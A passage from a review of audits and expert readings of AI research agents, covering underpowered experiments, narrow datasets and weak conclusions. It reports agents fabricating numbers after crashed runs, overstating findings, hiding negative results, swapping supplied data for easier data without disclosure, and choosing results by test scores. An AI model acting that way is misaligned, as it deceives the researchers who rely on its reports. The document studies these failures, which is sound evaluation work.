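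Some other evidence is consistent with their conclusion. Kimi Code had the highest rate of underpowered papers and spent the least time per paper, and Zhang and colleagues note that it didn't use its full budget. FARS had access to 160 GPUs for 417 hours, or about 400 GPU-hours per paper, and Tang and colleagues put its cost at about $1,120 per paper, more than 100 times that of ResearchArena. Reviewers still often complained that FARS papers used too few datasets. However, FARS limits each project to a fixed computing budget, so the size of the cluster does not show how much computing any one experiment could use.

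*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) also reports that spending does not predict quality. Among the systems compared, the cheapest did better with human reviewers than the most expensive, which had read 38 times as many input tokens. But tokens measure how much text the language model processed, and an agent can read more text without doing any more training runs.

### Fabrication in older systems

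The audits of older systems provide little evidence about scope, because many of the papers based their results on synthetic or placeholder data. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) collected 201 research tasks from workshops at machine-learning conferences. For ten of these tasks, Claude Code ran experiments using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In eight of the ten, the reported results were based on such data.

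Chen and colleagues traced this to failed runs. When the code crashed or a software package was missing, the agent made up plausible numbers and carried on, even when explicitly told not to make up results. The number of seeds is irrelevant for such a paper, because there was no experiment to repeat. The 80% figure is also very uncertain. With ten tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and Chen and colleagues picked the tasks by hand.

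In their comparison of reviewers, human experts, who mostly relied on the manuscript, caught some of the invented results because the numbers were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing, which should have scored about 0.5. A language model with access to the code and logs caught more, which supports the case for looking at artifacts.

MLReplicate covers six systems that mostly used OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025. Gaddipati and colleagues turned eight award-winning papers from ICML 2025 into specifications and asked each system to produce a paper from each specification. They obtained 45 manuscripts and rejected eight for being under three pages. Three automated reviewers accepted 10 of the remaining 37.

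Three human experts then reviewed each of those ten papers, and 59% of their evaluations reported fabricated or unsupported claims. The review form included questions about the choice of datasets, error bars and significance tests, but the main results concern fabrication and overall quality. The results would also be hard to convert into a rate of underpowered experiments, because one of the six systems, CycleResearcher, writes papers without running experiments, and two of the eight original papers were position papers, which argue for a view and may need no experiments.

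### What reviewers of the FARS papers complained about

The FARS papers are better evidence on scope. Tang and colleagues recruited volunteers, who wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the 166 papers. Most of the volunteers were PhD students, and nearly all were experienced reviewers. They could inspect each paper's code, logs and raw output. A language model then sorted the strengths and weaknesses they mentioned into categories.

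The volunteers complained of too few datasets or too narrow a range of domains in 46.8% of the reviews. They complained of poor generalization across settings equally often, of missing ablations in 31.9% of reviews, and of weak baselines in 30.1%.

Tang and colleagues also report that 92.9% of reviews mentioned some weakness in the experiments, including all 50 reviews that gave a 6, the highest rating any paper received. This figure is less informative than it appears because the review form asked for weaknesses, and a reviewer who likes a paper will usually name an experiment that could have been added. The volunteers also listed the experiments as a strength in 61.0% of the reviews. There is no matching set of human-written papers to show what rate would be normal.

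The complaints about datasets are more specific. They appear in 46.8% of reviews, but this figure can't be compared directly with ResearchArena's 49.6%, which is a share of papers, because a paper with three reviews has three chances to receive a complaint. Two of the volunteers also helped develop FARS, which may have softened the reviews slightly.

FARS writes short papers by design, each about a single hypothesis, which explains some of the complaints. Volunteers reviewed the papers under instructions not to penalise them for being short, but still often found the evidence too thin. Tang and colleagues accept that some of the papers fail to support their central claim even by the standard of a short paper.

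A narrow study could still do fairly well in review. One FARS paper tested a single change to a method for compressing language models and received ratings of 6, 6 and 4. The reviewers praised its clean comparison and its frank discussion of a modest accuracy gain that came with worse performance on another measure. These ratings were near the top of the range for FARS papers, since no reviewer gave any of them more than a 6.

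Tang and colleagues do not list too few repeats among the leading complaints. This is weak evidence that FARS ran enough repeats, because readers notice a missing dataset more readily than a missing seed, and human papers also often leave out the variation between runs.

### The 100-task study

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) is the largest audit in this group. Its 100 research tasks came from published papers in seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of agent software and language model attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs. The models included Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and several Chinese models. An AI judge read the complete record of each run and checked it for 45 kinds of failure.

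None of the 45 categories is "one dataset" or "one seed", so the study gives no rate of underpowered experiments. The closest categories concern how well the evidence supports the conclusions. The judge found exaggerated findings or concealed negative results in 78.1% of runs, conclusions that did not follow from the method in 77.5%, and missing limitations that undermined the findings in 62.2%. A general claim based on one dataset could fall under any of these categories, but so could many other faults.

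In one case, Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 compared agencies that rate companies on environmental and social grounds, using 17 ratings of only five companies. For several pairs of agencies, it reported a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, calculated from the two companies that both agencies had rated. Any two points lie on a straight line, so two companies with different ratings always produce a perfect correlation. GLM-5.2 also reported a 95% confidence interval based on the five companies, which made the result look precise.

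In another run, the model MiniMax-M3 tested a method that helps robots pick objects out of bins. To save computing time, it shrank the images from 4,056 × 3,040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. Its version succeeded on none of 50 test bins, and it concluded that the hypothesis was false. The original researchers had reported success rates of 82–91%. Fei and colleagues call this an under-powered reproduction, although 50 bins are enough to distinguish a success rate of 0% from one of 82%. Because the run tested only a scaled-down version of the method, its failure does not show that the hypothesis was false.

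In 82.5% of runs, the judge found that the agent had identified a serious flaw during its own review and left it uncorrected. One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network that had barely learned anything. It wrote in its review that the headline finding was "uninterpretable", but still opened its abstract with the simple model's 22.4% advantage. If agents treat narrow scope the same way, a paper's limitations section may be accurate even though its abstract leaves those limitations out.

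The percentages need some caution. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the experts had found about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge found about 81% of the failures the experts reported. Fei and colleagues do not give these figures for each kind of failure, so the error in any one rate is unknown. The judge found an average of 16 kinds of failure per run, and the study has no human projects for comparison. Most of the tasks come from sciences other than machine learning, where an agent may be limited to existing public data.

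Newer models have replaced all those tested in ResearchArena, MLR-Bench and MLReplicate, and the ones that Fei and colleagues tested are no longer the latest. Fabrication rates are probably the most outdated findings. Fei and colleagues found invented results in 3 of 100 runs with Opus 4.8, 3 of 100 with Sonnet 5 and 36 of 100 with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max. Unsupported claims, however, were about equally common in all eight systems, including the strongest.

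## Experts' readings of individual agent-written papers

Audits can show how many papers test only one dataset, but explaining why a particular paper used only one requires reading it closely, ideally along with its code and logs. Researchers have published a few such readings since 2024. For the earliest papers, people had chosen the datasets in advance. Later agents could choose their own data but still ran small or artificial tests, often reaching negative conclusions.

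### The AI Scientist and its templates

The first version of The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, began each project from a template, a small working experiment that people had written. *The AI Scientist* (2024) examines in detail one of the system's papers about diffusion models, which generate data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. These models usually generate images, but here they generated points on a plane that had to form a shape, such as a dinosaur. The system added a second branch to the network, meant to capture fine detail, and tested the new network on four datasets of such shapes.

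The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer, a language model that reviews finished papers, scored this one 5 out of 10, recommended rejection and listed the limited variety of datasets as a weakness. The system could not have avoided this weakness, because its developers had confined it to those four datasets with no way to download others. The paper is therefore not evidence of how widely an agent would test an idea if it could choose the datasets.

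The developers also found faults that more datasets would not have fixed. On one dataset the error rose from 0.090 to 0.093, but the system reported this as a 3.3% improvement. A coding mistake kept the new branch from processing the data at a finer scale, so the developers doubted the paper's explanation for the gains on other datasets.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) independently tested the same version. They asked it to make film recommendation algorithms use less energy. It tried 12 ideas, two of them supplied by the evaluators, and five failed because of coding errors. It wrote papers about the other seven, with no confidence intervals or significance tests. One paper presented a fall in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of an energy-efficient algorithm, but did not address whether training time normally varies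 by a second from run to run.

All seven papers used a single small dataset, MovieLens-100k. Beel and colleagues blamed their own template, which contained no other dataset. They think the system would probably have used more datasets if the template had included them, but they did not test this. In another experiment, the system's plan was to compare four settings of a method, but it mistakenly ran the same setting every time, so the plan alone would make the test look broader than it was.

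### The Automated Reviewer's errors

The Automated Reviewer rejected all seven of these papers, often because they used a single dataset. But when Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, it rejected nine, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted, so its rejections were weak evidence that a paper had too little data.

The developers' own tests, which covered many more papers, also show frequent errors. The direction of these errors has changed over time. The table compares two versions of the reviewer with human reviewers. The human figures come from an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees.

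| Reviewer | Accepted papers it would reject | Rejected papers it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | 52% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2024 version, on ICLR 2022 papers | 39% | 31% |
| Automated Reviewer, 2026 version, on ICLR 2025 papers | 17% | 52% |

Sakana AI concludes that the latest version of the automated reviewer is as reliable as human reviewers. Both score 66% on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accepted and rejected papers, but the automated reviewer makes the opposite mistakes to human reviewers. It would accept about half of the papers that ICLR rejected, so it is a poor filter for papers with too little evidence.

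Yamada and colleagues used this reviewer to show that The AI Scientist's papers improve with newer language models and with more experiments per paper. The reviewer's scores combine many qualities, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the system tested its ideas on more datasets or models. The papers used to test the effect of more experiments also came from work on only two image datasets.

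### The paper that passed workshop review

The second version of The AI Scientist writes its own code from scratch and can download public datasets. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* reports that the system's developers submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative and unexpected results. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which accepts about 70% of submissions. The developers then withdrew the paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

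The submitted papers were not typical of the system's output. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025), the developers chose three ideas from about 40, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best paper for each idea. They wanted to know whether the system could produce an acceptable paper at all, which a single success would show.

The accepted paper tests a way of helping neural networks combine familiar parts in new ways. During training, the system penalised a network for large changes in its internal representation from one symbol to the next. The details of the main experiment were:

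- **Data:** 1,000 artificial arithmetic expressions for training, such as "3+4", and 200 for testing.
- **Model:** a small LSTM, a kind of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and that Transformers have largely replaced. Side experiments tried a simpler network and an LSTM with an attention mechanism, which lets a network focus on relevant parts of its input.
- **Repeats:** three or four runs, a number that the developers supplied in their notes because the paper does not explain its error bands.

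The penalty did not raise test accuracy, which was about 84% without it. With 200 test items, that figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a point or two.

A worse problem is that about 57% of the data overlapped between training and test sets, even though the paper was supposed to measure performance on unseen combinations. If this means that 57% of the test expressions also appeared in training, only about 86 were new, and the margin of error on those alone would be about 8 points.

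The system also overlooked a positive result. The LSTM with attention scored 100%, far above the plain LSTM, but the paper describes the two as similar and concludes, contrary to its own data, that attention does not solve the problem. The developers ran further tests and found that the perfect score was mostly due to the task being easy. Accuracy fell significantly on harder expressions, so the paper's conclusion may hold there.

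The system's original plan was much broader. It included two established benchmarks for combining familiar parts, SCAN and COGS, as well as machine translation, a task that turns questions into database queries, and comparisons with rival methods. None of these appears in the accepted paper. The developers do not explain why, but the scaffold stopped any experiment after an hour and prompted the system to build a simple working version first. The repeats were probably kept because the scaffold has a step for rerunning an experiment with new seeds. The scaffold is also meant to end the tuning stage only once the code has run on at least two datasets, but this mainly checks that the code works.

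The workshop's reviewers noticed the narrow scope but still recommended acceptance, which is consistent with the lower standard for workshops. One wanted to see whether Transformers would do better, and another asked for other tasks so that the findings would generalise. Yamada and colleagues judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

### A single seed and a broken baseline

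*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Anthropic's Claude Code for the experiments and writing. The system tried four ideas, and only one resulted in a paper.

In one failed attempt, the agent was supposed to combine a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to actions, with a planner that searches through possible futures. It ran into time limits with only 1% of training complete and replaced the planner with a simpler, more familiar method. It then ran the experiment with a single seed, even though its instructions covered statistical validity. More seeds would have made the measurement more precise, but the experiment still would not have tested the assigned method.

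In another case, the system went on to test its hypothesis with a baseline that scored 95% below published results, so more repeats would not have made the comparison informative.

The attempt that succeeded was about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The agent tested whether inconsistency among a model's answers to the same prompt could reveal a jailbreak. It found that this often failed because well-trained models refuse in nearly identical words each time. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Three of the paper's four reviewers gave borderline scores and pointed to its limited scope, such as testing only one version of the detection method and few model families. The fourth, an AI reviewer, found no significant weaknesses.

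The paper's title claims only that stronger safety training "can" break this kind of detection, which a narrow test can support. However, people edited the draft with Claude Code to tone down overoptimistic statements about the results, so the accepted paper is poor evidence of how an unassisted agent would have worded its conclusion. The report also covers only four ideas with one run of each, which is too few to establish how often any of these failures occur.

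### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents much more freedom and found much stricter reviewers. They took research questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, and gave each question to an agent. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference. This method, which they call a shadow evaluation, prevents the agent from looking up the answer and uses a reviewer who has already spent months on the question.

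The first question was whether one can describe and control a language model's personas, the personality traits it displays, as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data without retraining for each new table. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when such a model's accuracy drops on new data. The alarm had to work without access to the correct answers and use some feature of these models that other kinds lack.

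Both agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, $3,000 in model credits, additional GPU credits, and full web access. The human authors helped set these budgets so that the agents could make a serious attempt. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute reviewed the personas paper, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto reviewed the TabPFN paper.

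| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The agents did well at the start of the projects. Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and fixed most technical problems without help. They began to struggle when they had to interpret their first results.

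### How six failed signals became "no signal"

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It tested them on real tables but created the changes in the data artificially. It used data that had changed naturally only in its last experiments. After its early failures, it argued that no alarm of the required kind could exist and spent the rest of the project on a paper defending that conclusion.

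The paper makes two negative claims, which need different kinds of evidence. One is that an alarm without access to the correct answers cannot detect a change in how those answers depend on the inputs if the inputs look the same as before. This claim needs no experiments, because the alarm uses only the inputs, and those have not changed.

The other claim is that the internal workings of a TabPFN-type model provide no better warning than methods that work with any model. The agent based this on a handful of measures it had designed itself, and Nguyen called generalizing from these to all possible signals "proof by example". He also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried really don't work, so its measurements may well be right even though its general conclusion does not follow.

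It is harder to say whether the general conclusion is false. The human authors had not yet published their paper when Kirgis and colleagues reported the results in August 2026, so outsiders could not check whether it contains a successful alarm of this kind.

The agent also recommended an alarm of its own, which uses only the model's predictions. In artificial tests it beat two existing methods, with an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On naturally changing data its AUROC fell to 0.60, and the agent did not run the two existing methods on that data. The drop suggests that results on the artificial tests did not reliably predict performance on real changes. The agent had used the same kind of test to reject its six original approaches.

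The order of the experiments made this problem worse. Kirgis and colleagues observe that the agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so hasty tests eliminated the best ideas first. Small tests often miss real effects, so an agent that moves on after each null result can easily drop a good idea for a less interesting one. Africa said that during the personas project, the hypotheses became "narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

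Later checks could have rescued good ideas, but the agents rarely returned to ones they had rejected. They were more careful with surprising positive results. When an experiment on a second tabular model seemed to overturn the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. It was right to check, but if it had examined its early failures as closely, it might have kept some of its hypotheses for longer.

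### A negative finding repeated on several models

The personas agent is a more complicated case because it did repeat its main negative finding widely. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration with three methods. After five hours, it had some basic positive results from the first method, and it did not pursue the other two. It then tried to show that training a trait into a model also changes behaviour outside the training. It found no such effect in an early test, so it dropped the claim and made the null result its finding.

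It scaled up only after that, repeating the experiment on Qwen models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters and on Llama 3, a second family of models. This test covers more models than many in the audits, and a reader who saw only the list of models could reasonably think the finding was solid.

Africa objected to parts of the experiment that stayed the same. The agent had chosen five traits by hand (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical), and when it added five more, the results did not extend to them. It trained the models on text full of words typical of the traits, then measured the traits mainly by counting such words. The training datasets were small, and the agent had written them itself or generated them with a model.

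The downstream tests looked for harmful behaviour, such as reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measure of success without doing the task. Such behaviour is difficult to produce even in good conditions, and Africa thought the weak training data was largely why the tests found none. Testing more models could not make up for the weak data, because every model learned from the same kind. One of the agent's AI reviewers similarly argued that there is little reason to expect harmful behaviour from a model that has learned only a harmless tone.

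Still, the agent put the paper's headline claim to a hard test. It compared its method of changing a model's weights with a rival technique that steers the model's internal activity, giving both the same training budget. The result overturned the claim, and the agent reported this.

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in either run that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. Before the experiment, 7 of the 12 collaborators they surveyed had expected selective reporting. In five cases a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) misreported results, but the main agent caught the error each time. An agent can therefore reach an unjustified negative conclusion without fabricating anything.

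### Reviews answered with caveats

Each agent could have its draft reviewed by three outside AI tools and by another copy of the model, which saw only the finished PDF. In 15 rounds of revision, the model reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. On the TabPFN paper, for instance, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not establish that no advantage exists.

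The agents mostly responded by weakening their claims and adding qualifications. TMLR's criteria recognise that this can be a legitimate answer to a criticism about scope. But a paper that keeps giving up claims may eventually have no interesting ones left. Nguyen credited the TabPFN agent with documenting its limitations thoroughly, but still gave its paper the lowest possible score. Africa complained that the hedging in the personas paper often hid what the agent had done.

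The reviews also contained many minor complaints, and the agents gave these about as much attention as the serious ones. Both agents relied too heavily on the most favourable outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. ResearchArena also found that this reviewer was poor at separating good papers from bad ones.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. They add that their experiment can't confirm this, because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

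Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent. The personas agent used just over a third and the TabPFN agent about 40%. One agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues think the agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. The agents also forgot or ignored instructions as the projects went on, including rules about how long to explore.

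To fix the scaffold after the pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked another model, Claude Fable 5, to study the logs and improve the agents' instructions. Like the agents, it relied too heavily on small samples. It put too much weight on a single example and made sweeping changes that did not address the main problems.

### The rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check whether OpenClaw or Opus 4.8 was the cause, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own scaffold, Codex. If this agent stopped early, the scaffold gave it a new review of its paper and had it continue.

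This time the agent ran out of money before it ran out of time, using its $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out different hypotheses and began larger tests of a promising one only when little remained. It had a few hundred dollars left for writing.

Like the Opus agents, the GPT-5.6 agent ran experiments that were too small and ended with a negative finding, but the immediate cause was different. The Opus agents had enough budget for larger tests and did not run them, while the GPT-5.6 agent no longer had enough. A larger budget might therefore have helped it, but so might better planning within the same budget. It did better than the Opus agents at finding and using a dataset that had changed naturally. It also recorded its hypotheses in advance and did not invent a positive result.

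### How far the two rejections generalise

The shadow evaluations give a very imprecise estimate of how often agents can do this kind of research. With no successes in two attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from zero to 84%. The detailed logs are more informative than the count because they show how agents that are capable and have ample resources can still reach weakly supported conclusions. They do not show how often this happens on other questions. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately chose questions that needed creativity, and more routine research might suit agents better. They plan follow-up experiments on more papers, with models including Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8.

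The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in a paper of their own. Africa wrote that the agent's paper missed the point of his, in a side comment he said he would leave out of a real review. Such comparisons could lower a score, but they probably don't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had not written competing papers and raised many of the same objections.

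Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon. They released the reviews and survey answers so that others could check their interpretation. They also released the logs and agent papers that would not reveal unpublished work. Their coauthors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or became stuck on their first ideas.

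A software bug may have contributed to the failures. It forced OpenClaw to restart the agent's session 14 times in the TabPFN run and 5 times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the two runs had similar problems despite the different numbers of restarts. That comparison is weak evidence because both runs had restarts. The Codex rerun is better evidence because it used a different scaffold and still had many of the same problems.

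The task also pushed the agents towards negative papers, because they had to submit something and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing. A researcher whose ideas had all failed might have abandoned the project, but for these agents a negative-results paper was the obvious way to finish. This may explain why the TabPFN agent wrote such a paper at the end of the week, but not why it gave up on a positive answer on the first day, when it still had most of its time and money.

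Larger experiments alone would probably not have made either paper acceptable to the experts. Kirgis and colleagues say that the experts objected mainly to the choice of experiments and data, and to how the agents responded to criticism, rather than to the number of experiments. Africa said he might raise his score if the agent ran experiments, including some to test whether its results depended on the five traits and the size of the training data. Nguyen asked for more datasets with natural changes, but said they would not change his score, because he wanted a new detection method.

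## Controlled tests of how agents choose experiments

The experts in the shadow evaluations objected mainly to the agents' choice of experiments and data. That choice is hard to study in a finished project because coding errors, time limits and the writing also shape the paper. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 isolate the choice by holding the other parts of the work constant or leaving them out.

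### Easy datasets or the first on the list

An agent that tests its method on four easy datasets may have picked them because they were easy, because they were well known, or at random. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, separated these explanations by using datasets that no model could have seen. They invented a task in which a program accepts or rejects a sequence of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". They made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave each a meaningless five-letter name, shuffled the list for every run and had the research agent choose four.

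The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was an invented "best existing score", which was higher for easier datasets. Luo and colleagues removed these scores in a control condition. An agent drawn to high scores should favour easy datasets only when it can see the scores, while one that chooses at random should pick from each of the five difficulty levels about equally often in both conditions.

The AI Scientist-v2 fitted the second pattern. The table shows how its choices were distributed.

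| | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores hidden | 18% | 18% | 23% | 18% | 23% |
| Scores shown | 47% | 16% | 12% | 9% | 16% |

The system may not have been trying to make its method look good. It may have taken a high score as a sign of an established benchmark, and a high existing score also leaves less room for an impressive improvement. Either way, a paper based on these choices would provide little evidence about harder problems. The percentages cover only the plans that named any datasets (350 of 1,000 with scores and 308 of 1,000 without), although every plan was supposed to name them.

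Agent Laboratory, another open-source system, ignored the scores. It took the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it chose datasets. Without scores, it did so in 79.6% of 927 runs. A random choice would produce those four about once in 4,845 runs. Because the list was shuffled, taking the first four happened to give a fair mix of difficulties. Real lists of datasets are rarely shuffled, and if they begin with the most popular ones, an agent that chooses this way will keep testing on the same few.

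Luo and colleagues told both systems to choose four datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how many the systems would have chosen on their own. Both systems were also built on models that are now outdated.

Another of their tests suggests that counting the datasets named in a paper can overstate what an agent tested. To catch systems that trained on the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so no method could legitimately score much above 80% or 70%. They found no such systems, but The AI Scientist-v2 reported accuracies of up to 100% because it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller subset or with data it had generated itself. It did this in 5 of 20 runs, and Agent Laboratory did it in 2 of 20. Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed neither case, and The AI Scientist-v2's papers sometimes omitted it too.

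### Choosing which result to report

Both systems run several experiments and then use a language model to pick the best one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues tested whether the model uses test scores to choose, which would produce a selection effect. They took five experiments from one project that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged, so the experiment with the best validation score had the worst test score. If the systems chose by validation score, as they should, the reversal would not change their choices.

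The reversal made a large difference. Agent Laboratory picked the experiment with the best validation score in 78.5% of trials before the reversal and 43.5% after it. For The AI Scientist-v2, the share fell from 82.0% to 31.5%, and it picked the experiment with the worst validation score in 49.0% of trials after the reversal, compared with none before. This is mostly a fault of the scaffolds, which pass the test results to the model making the choice. A developer could remove the problem by withholding those results. This comparison doesn't measure how much the reported scores are inflated.

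A reader of the finished paper would have trouble noticing any of this. Luo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit projects for four faults: poor choice of benchmarks, data leakage, misuse of metrics and after-the-fact selection. Half the projects had the fault being checked. The auditor was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% when it also saw the logs and code. For after-the-fact selection, the share of faulty projects it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

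At 74% accuracy, the auditor is still too unreliable to work alone. With logs and code, it caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. At those rates, if one project in ten had a given fault, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's warnings about it would be correct. False alarms were most common for benchmark choice, where it flagged 42% of the projects without that fault. Whether a dataset suits a claim is partly a matter of judgement and can't be determined from logs alone.

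### Sound experiments that settle nothing

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) studied experiment choice in much newer models and let them choose the question too. Six models each read seven language-processing papers published in August and September 2026 and proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper. Each model did this twice, once as a single agent and once as a team of several copies. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 415 experiments.

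For every experiment, the agent had to set a success threshold in advance, for example that one method would beat another by at least five percentage points. A separate coding agent then attempted all 415 experiments, including those the proposing agent had ranked last, and 412 produced a result. Researchers can't tell whether an agent was right to reject a proposal unless they run the rejected ones too.

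Three language models then audited each experiment. Kanke calls an experiment sound if the coding agent carried it out as proposed and the evidence is valid. In a later review, three models judged whether the evidence supported the hypothesis. Kanke calls the evidence informative if at least two of them judged it to be for the hypothesis, against it or mixed, rather than inconclusive.

The bank's complaints illustrate the difference. Suppose an agent predicts that easy-first training will beat random order by at least one point, tests this on 200 complaints, and finds the two-point lead from before. If the agent followed its plan and nothing leaked, the experiment is sound, and the lead passes the one-point threshold. But the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −2.4 to +6.4 points, so a reader still doesn't know which order is better. With 2,000 complaints and the same proportions,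 the experiment would be informative about these two trained copies.

GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, proposed sound experiments as often as the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, so an audit that only checked for errors would have found no difference between them. But only 38% of GPT-6 Luna's sound experiments were informative, compared with 74% of GPT-6.1 Sol's. With roughly 60 sound experiments per model, the 95% interval for this gap is about 20 to 52 percentage points if the experiments are independent. Experiments on the same paper may well not be independent, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

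An experiment can be inconclusive because it has too few test items or repeats, but also because it relies on a false assumption, such as that a small model can do the task at all. Kanke doesn't break down the inconclusive results by cause, so the 62% for GPT-6 Luna is not a rate of underpowered experiments.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

The models also used different criteria for success. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required the bound of a confidence interval to pass the threshold (in 59 and 63 of 70 experiments, respectively). The other models mostly used a point estimate, the single measured value. On the 200 complaints, a two-point lead passes a threshold of zero as a point estimate but fails if the lower end of the interval must be above zero.

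Among sound experiments, 22% of those that used a confidence bound passed, compared with 45% of those that used a plain threshold, which is a less strict test. A model's success rate is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its ideas. For one paper, four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. The reviewers judged that all four results supported this claim, but only the three agents that had set the threshold at 5 percentage points passed. The fourth had set it at 8 and failed.

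Testing a confidence bound protects against mistaking noise for a gain, but it doesn't make an experiment informative. GPT-6 Astra's sound experiments were informative 55% of the time, compared with 87% for Claude Opus 5.5 as a single agent and 72% as a team. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used a bound. GPT-6 Astra proposed less obvious experiments, which may be harder to settle with a small test. A bound also covers only the variation the experiment sampled.

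Half of the sound experiments that missed their predicted threshold were still informative, mostly because they gave evidence against the hypothesis. Of the sound experiments that passed, 20% were inconclusive.

### A study made of pilots

Every experiment had to run on a single A100 GPU within 45 minutes, using models of at most 8 billion parameters. These limits made each experiment a pilot study, as Kanke intended. The agents had to propose small tests of whether a direction was worth pursuing further, and to describe the larger study that success would justify. They were therefore not at fault for using only one dataset or model, and the study can't show whether they would have run a promising test on more datasets or models before drawing a general conclusion.

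The agents may have had room for more repeats, though. Reruns from scratch to check the results used about 8 minutes of GPU time on average, out of 35 allowed. The form agents filled in had a field for the number of repetitions, but the template showed a 1 there, which could have encouraged single runs. Kanke does not report how many repetitions the agents chose.

Pilots are only useful if someone picks the right ones to expand. The agents' first choices matched the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, against 20% for a random pick, but taking the experiment the agent had written first did about as well. The agents also favoured experiments likely to succeed: their first choices passed the threshold 47% of the time, compared with 29% for their last choices. An agent that allocated its budget by this ranking would often enlarge the tests whose outcome was easiest to predict.

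Language models made all the judgements in this study, and two of the three auditors were also among the models under test. The auditors agreed only moderately on whether evidence was valid and poorly on whether the coding agent had followed the proposal. To check the auditors, Kanke had another model plant a defect in each of ten experiments, and they caught eight. The study had no human comparison, so the results don't show whether a researcher with the same 45 minutes would design more informative tests.

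### Plans compared with published papers

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, compare models with human researchers, but only on their written plans. They took 300 papers from ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS and removed everything about the experiments. Seven models each read the research question, related work and method, then wrote a complete experimental plan. GPT-5.2 compared each plan with the published one and scored six parts of it from 0 to 5.

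The average total was 14.8 out of 30. The models did best at deciding what kinds of experiments a paper needs, such as ablations, and worst at choosing specific datasets, baselines and metrics. Average scores ranged from 1.6 to 2.4 for datasets and from 1.6 to 2.3 for baselines. A dataset score of 2 means the plan lacks some of the paper's key datasets, and a 1 means it lacks all of them but proposes reasonable substitutes. Web search made little difference for most models and lowered GPT-5.2's total.

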